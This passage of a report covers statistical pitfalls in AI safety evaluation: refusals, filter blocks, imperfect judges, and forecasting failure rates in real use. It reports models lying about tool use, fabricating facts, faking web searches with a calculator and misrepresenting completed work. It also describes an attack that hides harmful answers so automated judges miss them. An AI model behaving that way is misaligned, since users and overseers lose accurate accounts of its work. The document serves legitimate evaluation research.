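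Reporting the two rates separately shows the selection but does not remove it, because the bias rate still covers only completed answers. In the set about actions, Llama completed 27 answers about Americans and two about North Koreans, and two answers are too few for a reliable estimate under any scoring method.

The study shows that this kind of gap can occur, but it doesn't establish how common it is. It tested three small models, only one of which refused, and some of the refusals may have been reactions to sanctions on North Korea rather than to nationality itself.

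### A puzzle benchmark that ran into a filter

*EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) tested 25 models on 600 logic puzzles, most of them hidden in fictional documents such as letters, receipts and logbooks. Although the puzzles are harmless and test reasoning rather than safety, a content filter blocked 585 of Claude Fable 5.1's 600 attempts. One more attempt failed in transmission, and the model answered the other 14.

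Eisner scores how accurately a model reconstructs the facts of each puzzle, from 0 to 1. Fable 5.1 scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the puzzles it answered, but 0.023 over all 600 because missing answers count as zero. Neither figure measures the model's ability to solve these puzzles.

Fable 5.1's high scores come from 14 puzzles that a filter let through, for reasons nobody outside Anthropic can check. Several were among the hardest in the test, so the filter did not let through only easy ones. Fable 5.1 solved 10 of the 14 completely, including the required final action. Even if the filter had picked the puzzles at random, the 95% confidence interval for the model's success rate would run from about 42% to 92%, which includes the scores of both the best model in the test and some mediocre ones.

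The score of 0.023 has the opposite problem, because it treats 586 unanswered puzzles as if the model had got every fact wrong. It is a sensible score for the whole system, since a user who gave these puzzles to the product would have got almost nothing back, but the model's own score could be anywhere from 0.023 to 1.00.

Eisner says the same about lower limits and writes that the paper does not rank such models as zeros. But the main leaderboard sorts models by their score over all 600 puzzles, which puts Fable 5.1 last. Dividing each model's total by the number of puzzles it answered gives a very different order.

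| Model | Puzzles answered | Score over all 600 | Score over answered puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 600 | 0.966 | 0.97 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 591 | 0.919 | 0.93 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 550 | 0.906 | 0.99 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 600 | 0.680 | 0.68 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 393 | 0.625 | 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 424 | 0.573 | 0.81 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14 | 0.023 | 0.99 |

Claude Fable 5 rises from 23rd place to third when only answered puzzles count and we exclude Fable 5.1, which answered 14. Over all 600 puzzles, Fable 5 scores below Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model that no filter interrupted.

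The order in the last column isn't reliable either. GPT-6 Astra overtakes GPT-6 Sol there, but Astra's 50 missing answers were transmission failures that Eisner says spiked at the highest difficulty level. Its average therefore omits many of the puzzles on which it was most likely to lose points. A fairer comparison would score Sol on the 550 puzzles that Astra answered, which is possible because Eisner has published all the individual results.

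For Claude Opus 5, the blocks depended on how Eisner presented the puzzle. The filter stopped all 120 puzzles written in formal notation and 56 of the other 480. Since the format of every puzzle is known, an analyst could treat most of the gaps as missing at random, but the test does not measure how well Opus 5 handles formal notation.

### Rates that cover only some of the cases

A rate can leave out cases by definition, without any filter or error. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a "hallucination rate" for its factual quiz AA-Omniscience:

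incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The denominator excludes correct answers. In November 2026 the company announced a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. This means that, of the questions the model failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 59% and a partial answer or none to the rest. It does not mean that 59% of all the model's answers were wrong.

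This rate is useful, but it can get worse as a model gets better. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, answers 30 incorrectly and declines 30. Its hallucination rate is 30/60, or 50%. An improved version answers 65 correctly, answers 25 incorrectly and declines 10. It makes fewer mistakes, but its rate rises to 25/35, or 71%, because the rate covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly, and the improved version has fewer of those.

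*AA-Omniscience* (2025) also includes an index for the quiz that counts every question and scores a wrong answer lower than declining to answer. If each right answer adds one point and each wrong answer deducts one, the score of the improved version in the example would go from 10 to 40.

A comparison of models' error rates can depend on whether declined questions are included in the denominator. In an exchange of tests with Anthropic, OpenAI (2025) gave its own models and two Claude models short factual questions without web access. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined far more often than OpenAI's o3 and made far fewer errors over all questions, which made them safer for a user who might believe a wrong answer. Among the questions they attempted, however, their ratio of correct to incorrect answers was about the same as o3's.

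Refusals varied by topic. Sonnet 4 declined 81% of music questions and answered only 25% of the rest correctly. It declined about 33% of history questions, a topic on which nearly all the models did relatively well. If a model declines mainly the questions it would get wrong, its accuracy on the rest overstates how much it knows.

The wording of a result can also reveal that some runs were left out of the denominator. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, a December 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute on its hardest simulated company network, states that both models broke in during "every completed run" and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. A run that stops early because the model got stuck or used up its budget is a failed attack, so readers need to know how many runs did not finish.

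EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, before an unrelated infrastructure problem halted its twelfth. GPT-6 Astra's success rate is 100% if that run is excluded and 92% if it is counted as a failure, which is not an important difference. These results describe the models rather than deployed systems, because the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

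### Which treatment fits which claim

The right way to count a refusal or a block depends on what the evaluator wants to claim.

| Claim | Refusal by the model | Block by a filter |
|---|---|---|
| How often users receive harmful output | Safe outcome | Safe outcome |
| How often the model alone produces harmful output | Safe outcome | Missing |
| What the model is able to do | Missing | Missing |
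| How well the product handles legitimate requests | Failure | Failure |
| Whether the system treats groups equally | Separate outcome | Separate outcome |

Counting a blocked request as a safe outcome assumes that no fallback model then gives a harmful reply. If a request is blocked in a test of the model alone, the evaluator has not switched off every filter.

The most serious mistake is to count refusals as failures in a test of dangerous abilities, because a model that can explain how to make a weapon but refuses to do so then appears unable to. Anyone who removes the refusal training or finds a jailbreak will get the explanation. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an analysis of older models by the research organization FAR.AI, avoids this mistake by measuring knowledge and compliance separately. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70% to 75% of multiple-choice questions on hazardous chemistry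 correctly. When the researchers rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with 50% and o1 with fewer than 15%. If they had used only the rewritten requests and scored refusals as wrong answers, o1's knowledge of chemistry would have seemed much worse than GPT-4o's.

How to score a technical error depends on whether users would encounter it too. If the deployed product often times out on long requests, those timeouts are part of its performance and belong in a system-level score. A timeout counts as a failure for a claim about usefulness and as a safe outcome for a claim about harmful output. A crash in the evaluator's software affects no users, so the evaluator should rerun the case where possible and otherwise report it as missing.

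## Labels from imperfect judges and partial human review

Even when a test has an output for every prompt, the measured rate can be wrong because the judge mislabeled some outputs. Few teams can pay people to read tens of thousands of outputs, so the judge is usually a language model or a keyword rule. Its mistakes can shift a score by more than the difference between two models' scores.

### How a judge's mistakes change the rate

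The true positive rate (TPR), which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. Suppose each goal gets one output and a share α of the outputs are truly harmful. The judge flags TPR × α of all outputs correctly and FPR × (1 − α) by mistake, so the expected attack success rate is

E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

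Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that a judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still compare them unfairly. In their example, each system produces harmful output half the time, and the judge labels 80% of each system's outputs correctly. The expected score is 0.46 for system A and 0.60 for system B. These figures imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on A's outputs, and 0.90 and 0.30 on B's. A looks safer because the judge misses more of its harmful outputs and raises fewer false alarms about it.

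In practice, judges can make an error more often with one model than with others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which both a rule-based judge and GPT-4 often misclassified one kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely did so with other models.

In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured both error rates for seven automated safety judges. Four models answered 8,877 disguised harmful requests in Chinese, and about 20% of the answers were unsafe according to the study's reference labels. The last column below applies the formula to four of the judges.

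| Judge | TPR | FPR | Unsafe share the judge would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 23% | 3% | 7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43% | 8% | 15% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 64% | 12% | 23% |
| PolyGuard | 43% | 69% | 64% |

YuFeng-XGuard comes closest to the true rate of 20%, but only because its mistakes nearly cancel out. It misses more than a third of the unsafe answers, and 44% of the answers it flags are safe. If 2% of the answers had been unsafe, it would have reported 13%.

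The judges' error rates also depend on the attack. One of the study's attacks hides a harmful answer in the first characters of successive pieces of text and asks the model to extract it. This attack worked 91% of the time, more often than any other, but the judges caught between 1% and 26% of the resulting unsafe answers. Ranking attacks by these judges' scores would badly underrate it.

### Correcting for known error rates

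If testers know a judge's error rates, they can solve the formula for α:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5 for system A and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5 for system B, which is correct for both. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI judges and adds a confidence interval and a way to choose which outputs people label so that the interval is shorter. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) works out how the estimate behaves in large samples.

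The correction needs separate error rates for each system. If testers pooled the human labels for A and B, they would get a TPR of 0.83, an FPR of 0.23, and corrected scores of 0.38 and 0.62. The false gap between the systems would grow from 0.14 to 0.23, because the correction divides it by 0.60. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) makes the general point that testers can reuse one set of error rates across models only if the judge errs equally often on all of them.

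The formula also breaks down when TPR and FPR are equal, since the judge's flags then carry no information. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a deployed AI agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality check flagged none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects, so both rates were zero in that sample. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the underlying AI judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, but the developers had connected the check only to crashes and a few fixed rules.

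### Why rare failures are hard to correct

Suppose 0.1% of a model's outputs are harmful, and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%. It will flag about 2.1% of outputs, and 96% of those flags will be false alarms. To correct the score, testers estimate the FPR from 500 outputs that people have labeled harmless. If the judge flags ten of these, the corrected rate is the true 0.1%. If it flags nine, the corrected rate is 0.33%, and if it flags eleven, the corrected rate is −0.13%.

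The estimate is therefore either three times too high or impossible, depending on a single output in the validation set. If half of the model's outputs were harmful, the same change would move the estimate by only about 0.1 percentage points. Testers would need human labels for about 100,000 harmless outputs to reduce the standard error to half the true rate of 0.1%.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example from a survey in East Africa, where 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for misclassification lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About 80% of the variance comes from uncertainty in the false positive rate, because the validation study included only 32 people without HIV.

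AI evaluations have the same difficulty. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of the four corrected rates for a film catalog fell below zero. The study estimated the judge's specificity (1 − FPR) from only three labeled examples, and it kept the uncorrected rates as its main result.

When flags are rare, it is often easier for people to read all of them. In 100,000 outputs, the judge described above would flag about 2,090, and reviewers could find the 90 that are harmful. Google similarly reviews content flagged by its automated safety evaluations for egregious or dangerous material, according to its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. Reviewing only flagged outputs removes false alarms but does not find the harmful outputs that the judge missed.

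### When people read only what the judge flagged

If people review only flagged outputs, every harmful output they find is one the judge flagged. The judge's true positive rate among reviewed outputs is then 100%, no matter how many harmful outputs it missed. Medical researchers call this verification bias. For example, doctors usually recommend a biopsy for prostate cancer only when a blood test gives a high reading, so they know little about cancer in men with low readings.

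Reviewing a few unflagged outputs as well does not remove the bias unless analysts adjust for the small share they reviewed. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate this with a cancer scan whose results doctors check by biopsy. The table uses their numbers, with an AI judge in place of the scan and human review in place of the biopsy.

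| | Found harmful | Found harmless | Reviewed | All outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 35 | 40 | 400 |

Among the reviewed outputs, the judge flagged 50 of 55 harmful ones, which suggests a true positive rate of 91%. It also flagged 25 of 60 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 42%. But people reviewed three-quarters of the flagged outputs and only a tenth of the others.

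The Begg–Greenes correction applies the share of harmful outputs among the reviewed outputs in each row to the whole row. Two-thirds of the reviewed flagged outputs were harmful, so we expect about 67 harmful outputs among all 100 flagged outputs. One in eight of the reviewed unflagged outputs was harmful, so we expect 50 among all 400.

| | Estimated harmful | Estimated harmless | All outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
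| Flagged | 67 | 33 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 350 | 400 |

The TPR is now 67 / 117, or 57%, and the FPR is 33 / 383, or 9%. With these error rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula corrects the judge's raw score from 20% to 23%, which matches the 117 harmful outputs out of 500. With the uncorrected error rates, it would give −44%.

Begg–Greenes assumes that whether someone reviews an output depends only on the flag. If reviewers picked the 40 unflagged outputs because users had complained about them, these would probably contain more harm than the other 360, and the estimate of 50 would be too high. Analysts who know what influenced the selection can apply the correction separately within each group, such as outputs with and without complaints, provided the unreviewed cases in each group are missing at random. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* does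 this for breast cancer, using imaging and clinical information.

The correction also depends heavily on a few missed cases. If reviewers had found two harmful outputs among the 40 instead of five, the corrected TPR would be 77%, and if they had found none, it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because the researchers had seen no missed cases. A single missed case would have lowered it to 70%.

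### A large set of labels with the same gap

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) has a much larger set of human labels, but they cover only flagged outputs. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models and used an automated judge, StrongREJECT, to select outputs for human review. People labeled 6,642 of the flagged outputs and found 1,437 (22%) harmful. The researchers left out the unflagged outputs because most were plain refusals and labeling them would have used up the budget.

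These labels are strong evidence about false alarms. False alarms matter most for best-of-K attacks, which give the judge many chances to make a mistake. The study multiplies each attack's reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. In one comparison, a best-of-K attack had the highest reported rate but the lowest rate after this adjustment.

But multiplying by precision leaves out the harm the judge missed. In the table above, it would lower the 20% score to 13%, although the true rate is 23%.

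The study's best-known finding, that judges do little better than chance, also depends on this selection. The researchers tested four other judges on 2,746 of the labeled outputs, half of them harmful, and found that many judges' accuracy was close to 50%. StrongREJECT had flagged all of these outputs, so each one either was truly harmful or had already fooled one judge, and the test excluded most of the easy refusals that nearly any judge would label correctly. The judges' accuracy over everything the models wrote is probably much higher.

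### Reviewing a random share of the rest

A simpler remedy is to have people review a random share of the unflagged outputs from the start. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) does this for a system that checks medical claims. The main audit covered only claims that the system had rejected, so it could not show how many wrong claims the system had accepted. The researchers sampled 300 accepted claims and had a second AI judge assess them, which disagreed with the system on 11. A clinical expert then reviewed those 11 claims and 89 chosen at random from the other 289, without seeing any model's verdict.

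With this design, the expert reviews the most suspicious claims, and the estimate stays unbiased as long as the analysis weights the two groups differently. Each of the 89 claims counts as 289 / 89, or about 3.2 claims, and each of the 11 counts as one.

A small random review can still miss many harmful outputs. If people read 100 unflagged outputs and find nothing harmful, up to about 3% of all unflagged outputs could still be harmful, at 95% confidence. In a test with 10,000 unflagged outputs, that would be up to about 300 missed cases.

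When people label a random sample of the whole test, analysts can also adjust the human estimate using the judge's flag rates, which avoids dividing by TPR − FPR. Suppose people find 6% of the sample harmful, while the judge flags 10% of the sample and 12% of the whole test. The sample seems to contain slightly less harm than the whole test, so the analyst raises the 6% by part of the two-point difference, perhaps to 7%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes PPI++, a version of this method that sets the size of the adjustment to make the estimate as precise as possible.

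### How much judges disagree

Many published scores come with no human labels, but comparing judges can still show how much a score depends on the choice of judge. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) examined Garak, a popular open-source tool that attacks a model automatically and reports how often the attacks succeed. They ran 25 types of attack on three models and collected about 23,000 outputs. Garak's own judges, mostly keyword and pattern rules, labeled each output, and so did a language model, Grok 4.1.

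The two sets of labels disagreed on 1.3% to 97% of outputs, depending on the attack. Disagreement exceeded 5% for 22 of the 25 attacks and 50% for six. To find out which judge was right, the researchers used GPT-5.2 as a referee on those 22 attacks. Grok agreed with the referee 89% of the time and Garak's judges 72%, although Garak's judges agreed with it more often than Grok did on four attacks.

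The referee makes mistakes too. It agreed with the human label on 93% of 200 outputs labeled by one of the researchers. If it is wrong on 7% of all outputs, Grok's true accuracy is between 82% and 96% and Garak's is between 65% and 79%, so Grok would still be more accurate. The paper also reports that success rates can vary by up to 33 percentage points depending on the judge. That figure is a worst case, which assumes that every disagreement with the referee shifts the rate in the same direction.

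Changing the judge's instructions can matter almost as much. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of a judge prompt and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 use each one to label six models' replies to 400 harmful requests. Depending on the version, DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful replies ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Rewording the prompt while keeping its structure and framing the same moved that rate by up to 20 percentage points.

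DeepSeek V3 ranked as the least safe model and MiniMax M2 as the safest under nearly all the prompts, but models in the middle often swapped places. Much of the variation came from copyright requests, where the rate moved by almost 40 points. It moved by 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests, so the problem may be much smaller for some of the most dangerous subjects. The study has no human labels, so we can't tell from it which prompt is best.

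### Checking a filter without reading its traffic

The same questions apply to the filters in a deployed system, but the provider may have promised not to read its customers' requests, in which case people cannot label even a random share of them. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) proposes a partial substitute, which is to train a second model on public, labeled data to predict whether each of the filter's decisions is correct, and then apply that model to the private requests.

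The Microsoft researchers tested this on three open filters and 13 public datasets. They held out one dataset at a time and trained on the rest, to imitate the change from test data to real use. On their own, the filters were right on 58% to 69% of inputs, averaged over the datasets. The table compares these accuracies with how often the best version of CorrectGuard was right about whether the filter had made a mistake.

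| Filter | Filter's decisions that were correct | CorrectGuard's verdicts that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 69% | 83% |

Someone who assumed that the filter never makes mistakes would be right as often as the first column shows, so the difference between the columns is CorrectGuard's contribution.

In these versions, GPT-5.4 reads the requests and no person does. Some providers don't allow that either, so the researchers also tried replacing each text with a scrambled numerical fingerprint. The gain then almost disappeared, ranging from −0.5 to 3.1 percentage points.

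CorrectGuard is better at ranking decisions than at measuring a filter's overall accuracy. Using the best rankings, a provider could accept 38% to 52% of a filter's decisions with an error rate of 15%, and send the rest to a stronger automated check. But the predicted probabilities differed from the actual share of correct decisions by at least 21 percentage points on average. Faulkner and colleagues therefore advise against using these probabilities as estimates of accuracy in production.

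### What counts as harm

All these corrections assume that each output has a correct label. Chouldechova and colleagues object that studies of attacks seldom define the target behavior, and that a judge's accuracy means little without a definition. Human labels don't solve this problem if labelers get different instructions in each study.

The studies above do use different standards for harm. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, malicious code could count as harmful even if it would not run, because the labelers were looking for willingness to comply. Zhang's prompts required specific, usable information. Yang and colleagues labeled as unsafe a faithful translation of a sentence calling smoking one of life's pleasures, because the translation passed on a harmful message. A judge that is accurate by one of these standards could do badly by another, and correcting its score would give a different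 α for each standard.

Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that where a company policy or regulation governs the behavior, the right label is an expert's ruling on whether the output breaks it. A written policy gives the judge's error rates a fixed meaning and lets reviewers resolve disagreements by consulting the text. But labels based on a policy can't show that the policy prohibits the right things. If testers score two companies' products against each company's own policy, the scores measure different things even if the judges are perfect.

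An AI judge may not apply a written definition consistently. Zhang's 12 prompts all contained the same definition of harm, but the results still varied by 24 points. Outsiders may also be unable to check the labels. Yang and colleagues based theirs on an unpublished internal policy with 269 specific risks.

The study labels answers "disputed" when reviewers could not settle them. Only 465 of its 37,660 answers have this label, but 215 of those come from a single attack that asks for answers in code. The study leaves disputed answers out, which gives an unsafe rate of 9.7% for that attack. Including them would put the rate between 8.7%, if all of them were safe, and 18.7%, if all were unsafe.

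## Estimating how often failures occur in ordinary use

Even if every output is labeled correctly, a test's failure rate applies only to that test's mix of requests. Difficult requests make up a much larger share of safety tests than of real use, because developers pick prompts that earlier models handled badly. To estimate how often a product fails in use, evaluators can reweight the test cases to match real use or test the model on a sample of real requests.

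### Weighting the test cases

Weighting means counting each tested case in proportion to how under-represented its kind is in the test. If x is the kind of request, the weight is

w(x) = p_use(x) / p_test(x),

which is that kind's share of real use divided by its share of the test. If r(x) is the failure rate on kind x, the weighted average over the test is

Σ p_test(x) w(x) r(x) = Σ p_use(x) r(x).

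The test shares cancel, leaving the failure rate in use.

Suppose a test has 10,000 cases of two kinds.

| Kind of request | Share of test | Share of use | Weight | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 90% | 0.05% | 0.0006 | 20% |
| Ordinary | 10% | 99.95% | 10 | 0.1% |

The unweighted failure rate is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 0.1%, or about 18%. The rate in use is 0.0005 × 20% + 0.9995 × 0.1%, or about 0.11%. Ordinary requests account for ten of every eleven failures in use but contribute almost nothing to the 18%.

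A change in the model can also affect the two rates differently. If a new model fails half as often on hard cases, its failure rate on the test falls from 18% to 9%, but its failure rate in use falls only from 0.11% to 0.105%. If it instead fails twice as often on ordinary requests, its failure rate on the test stays at 18% while its failure rate in use nearly doubles.

Survey statisticians call this weighting post-stratification. They sort the cases into groups, calculate a rate in each group and average the rates by the groups' shares of the target population. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) uses it to correct a benchmark whose questions had been rewritten in different writing styles. The rewriting failed more often on hard questions, so the remaining questions were too easy as a set. The researchers sorted the original questions into ten groups by how well a panel of models had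 answered them, then gave each group its original share of the total.

With many characteristics, there are too many groups to count separately, so epidemiologists pool the two datasets and train a model to predict which one each case came from. If a test prompt has features that are three times as common in real use as in the test, it gets a weight of three. Webster-Clark, Breskin and colleagues demonstrate the method in *Transporting* (2025) by weighting a breast cancer trial of 3,871 patients, enrolled between 2002 and 2010, to resemble 46,739 women diagnosed between 2018 and 2022. The groups differed so much in age and tumor type that the weights could not balance all the other characteristics. The records also differed, with one tumor marker unknown for 53% of the trial patients but only 10% of the later group. Evaluators would have a similar problem if they labeled test prompts by hand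 and traffic with a classifier.

### What weighting costs and what it cannot fix

Large weights make an estimate less precise. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²,

where the sums run over all test cases. In the example it is about 1,000, so nine-tenths of the 10,000 cases are almost useless for this purpose. The remaining 1,000 ordinary cases should contain about one failure. If they happen to contain none, the estimated rate in use is 0.01%, and if they contain two, it is 0.21%.

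*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to recover some precision when only a few cases have reliable labels. The method adjusts the weighted rate using easily obtained signals available for every case, such as an AI judge's scores. The paper develops the theory for scores weighted to match deployment, but its experiments cover other uses of the method, on benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning.

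For weighting to be valid, cases of the same kind must have the same outcome rates in the test and in use, and every kind that occurs in use must also occur in the test. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) states these conditions for the general case.

The first condition fails if the test prompts within a kind are unusually hard. Suppose the "ordinary" prompts in the example were awkward borderline questions, and everyday requests fail only 0.02% of the time. The true rate in use would then be 0.03%, and the weighted estimate of 0.11% would be nearly four times that. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that leaving out relevant characteristics can bias both the weights and any model used to predict the outcomes, so combining weights with such a model does not necessarily help. Weighting by topic would not undo the selection in a benchmark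 built from an earlier model's failures, because those prompts are harder than other prompts on the same topic.

If the second condition fails, computing the weight would require dividing by zero. For example, a test without any long coding sessions contains no information about failures in them, however the other cases are weighted. When a trial's rules exclude some patients altogether, *Transporting randomized trial results to estimate counterfactual survival functions in target populations* recommends considering a narrower target population to avoid excessive extrapolation. An evaluator could likewise limit the claim to short conversations.

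Weighting can also help researchers who over-sample failures on purpose. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) draws outputs from an amplified version of a model that fails much more often. In one example, 124 of 1,024 outputs were failures. Each failure is weighted by its probability under the target model divided by its probability under the amplified one. These weights are exact because a language model assigns a probability to every output, whereas nobody knows the exact probability that a user will send a given prompt. But a few failures can still account for most of the total weight, and a batch of practical size can miss failures that the amplified model rarely produces. The paper therefore reports an extrapolated failure rate and uses the weighted estimate as a check.

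*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples from the original model instead of using a second one, and periodically shifts effort toward unfinished replies that look likely to end in the rare failure. Both methods reduce the computation needed to find rare outputs, but evaluators still need a realistic set of prompts to estimate how often they occur in ordinary use.

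### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A sample of real requests already roughly matches the mix of requests in ordinary use, so it needs little weighting. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method that uses such a sample, Deployment Simulation, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The method takes a random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, keeps each conversation up to the sampled message (the "prefix"), and has an unreleased model write the next reply.

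An AI grader then checks the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as hateful content or lying about using a tool. The share of replies that show each kind is the forecast of its rate in the new model. After release, the researchers apply the same grader to real replies and compare the results with the forecasts. They used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

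For GPT-5.4, the paper gives these rates per 100,000 replies, among others.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

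OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all its forecasts, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. The rate of lying about tools tripled, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. Calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web, was 21 times as common as predicted.

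Williams and colleagues traced the large errors mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. In that test, any gap between the simulated and actual rates had to come from the simulation or from chance. Without the error from the simulation, the largest miss would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect the main cause was a difference in the software that generated the replies, which they say they have since fixed.

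The forecasts predict what the grader will flag, and when failures are this rare, many of the flags may be false alarms. Because the same grader produces both the forecast and the later measurement, the two could match closely even if many of the flags were false alarms.

### Comparison with challenging prompts

Williams and colleagues also compared failure rates in ordinary use with those on challenging prompts like the ones in OpenAI's Production Benchmarks. The table shows some of their figures for GPT-5.4.

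| Category | Failure rate on challenging prompts | Failures per 100,000 replies in use | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 331 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 146 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,234 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |

The ratios vary so much that no single factor could convert failure rates in tests into failure rates in use. Even the order of the categories changes. GPT-5.4 failed more often on the violence prompts than on the sexual content prompts, but in use it produced disallowed sexual content eight times as often as disallowed violence. Safeguards may explain some of the gap between tests and use, since OpenAI switched them off for the corresponding tests of GPT-6 Astra.

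Deployment Simulation was better than challenging prompts at predicting whether a failure would become more or less common. Across three releases, the rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and challenging prompts in seven (54%). Three of the six wrong predictions from challenging prompts were for extremism, where every model scored 0% on the test, which therefore predicted no change. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and challenging prompts in 16.

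This is good evidence for the simulation, although 13 cases is a small sample and categories within one release may rise or fall together. The direction of a change is also easier to predict than the rate, because the researchers compared simulations of the new and old models, and errors common to both tended to cancel.

The simulation did less well against a simple forecast that each failure would be as common as it was with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories and had no overall advantage. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. But nobody knows before release which categories will change, and picking the ones that did favors the simulation, because a forecast of no change must be wrong there.

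The researchers registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts before release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones after release but before seeing the results. They later corrected two data errors, both of which had favored their method. After the corrections, the simulation outperformed estimates of failure rates based on challenging prompts in six of nine categories, down from eight. The difference remained statistically significant (p = 0.047), but the researchers say it should not be treated as a confirmatory result.

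### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Only the provider has its users' private conversations, so the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users had received free access to older OpenAI models for sharing their chats. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

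A 2.44-fold error is small for conversations that old. An outside auditor could use such a forecast to tell a common failure from a rare one, but it would not be precise enough to show that a failure had become 30% less common.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion article, examines where the forecasts go wrong. Errors were about 37 times larger for six agent-related categories, such as misrepresenting completed work, than for the rest. WildChat has few conversations of that kind. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. This is again the problem of missing kinds of conversation, and weighting could do little to correct it.

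The article also confirms that OpenAI's full set of safeguards was running when the researchers measured both the WildChat rates and the rates in actual use. Both are therefore system-level scores, unlike most of the jailbreak results in OpenAI's system cards.

### Replaying coding tasks

Conversations with agents are harder to replay because a model that edits files or sends messages needs something to act on. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. For the 54,218 internal coding tasks in the GPT-6 Astra card, another language model therefore simulated the tools' responses, with access to a reconstructed copy of the workspace.

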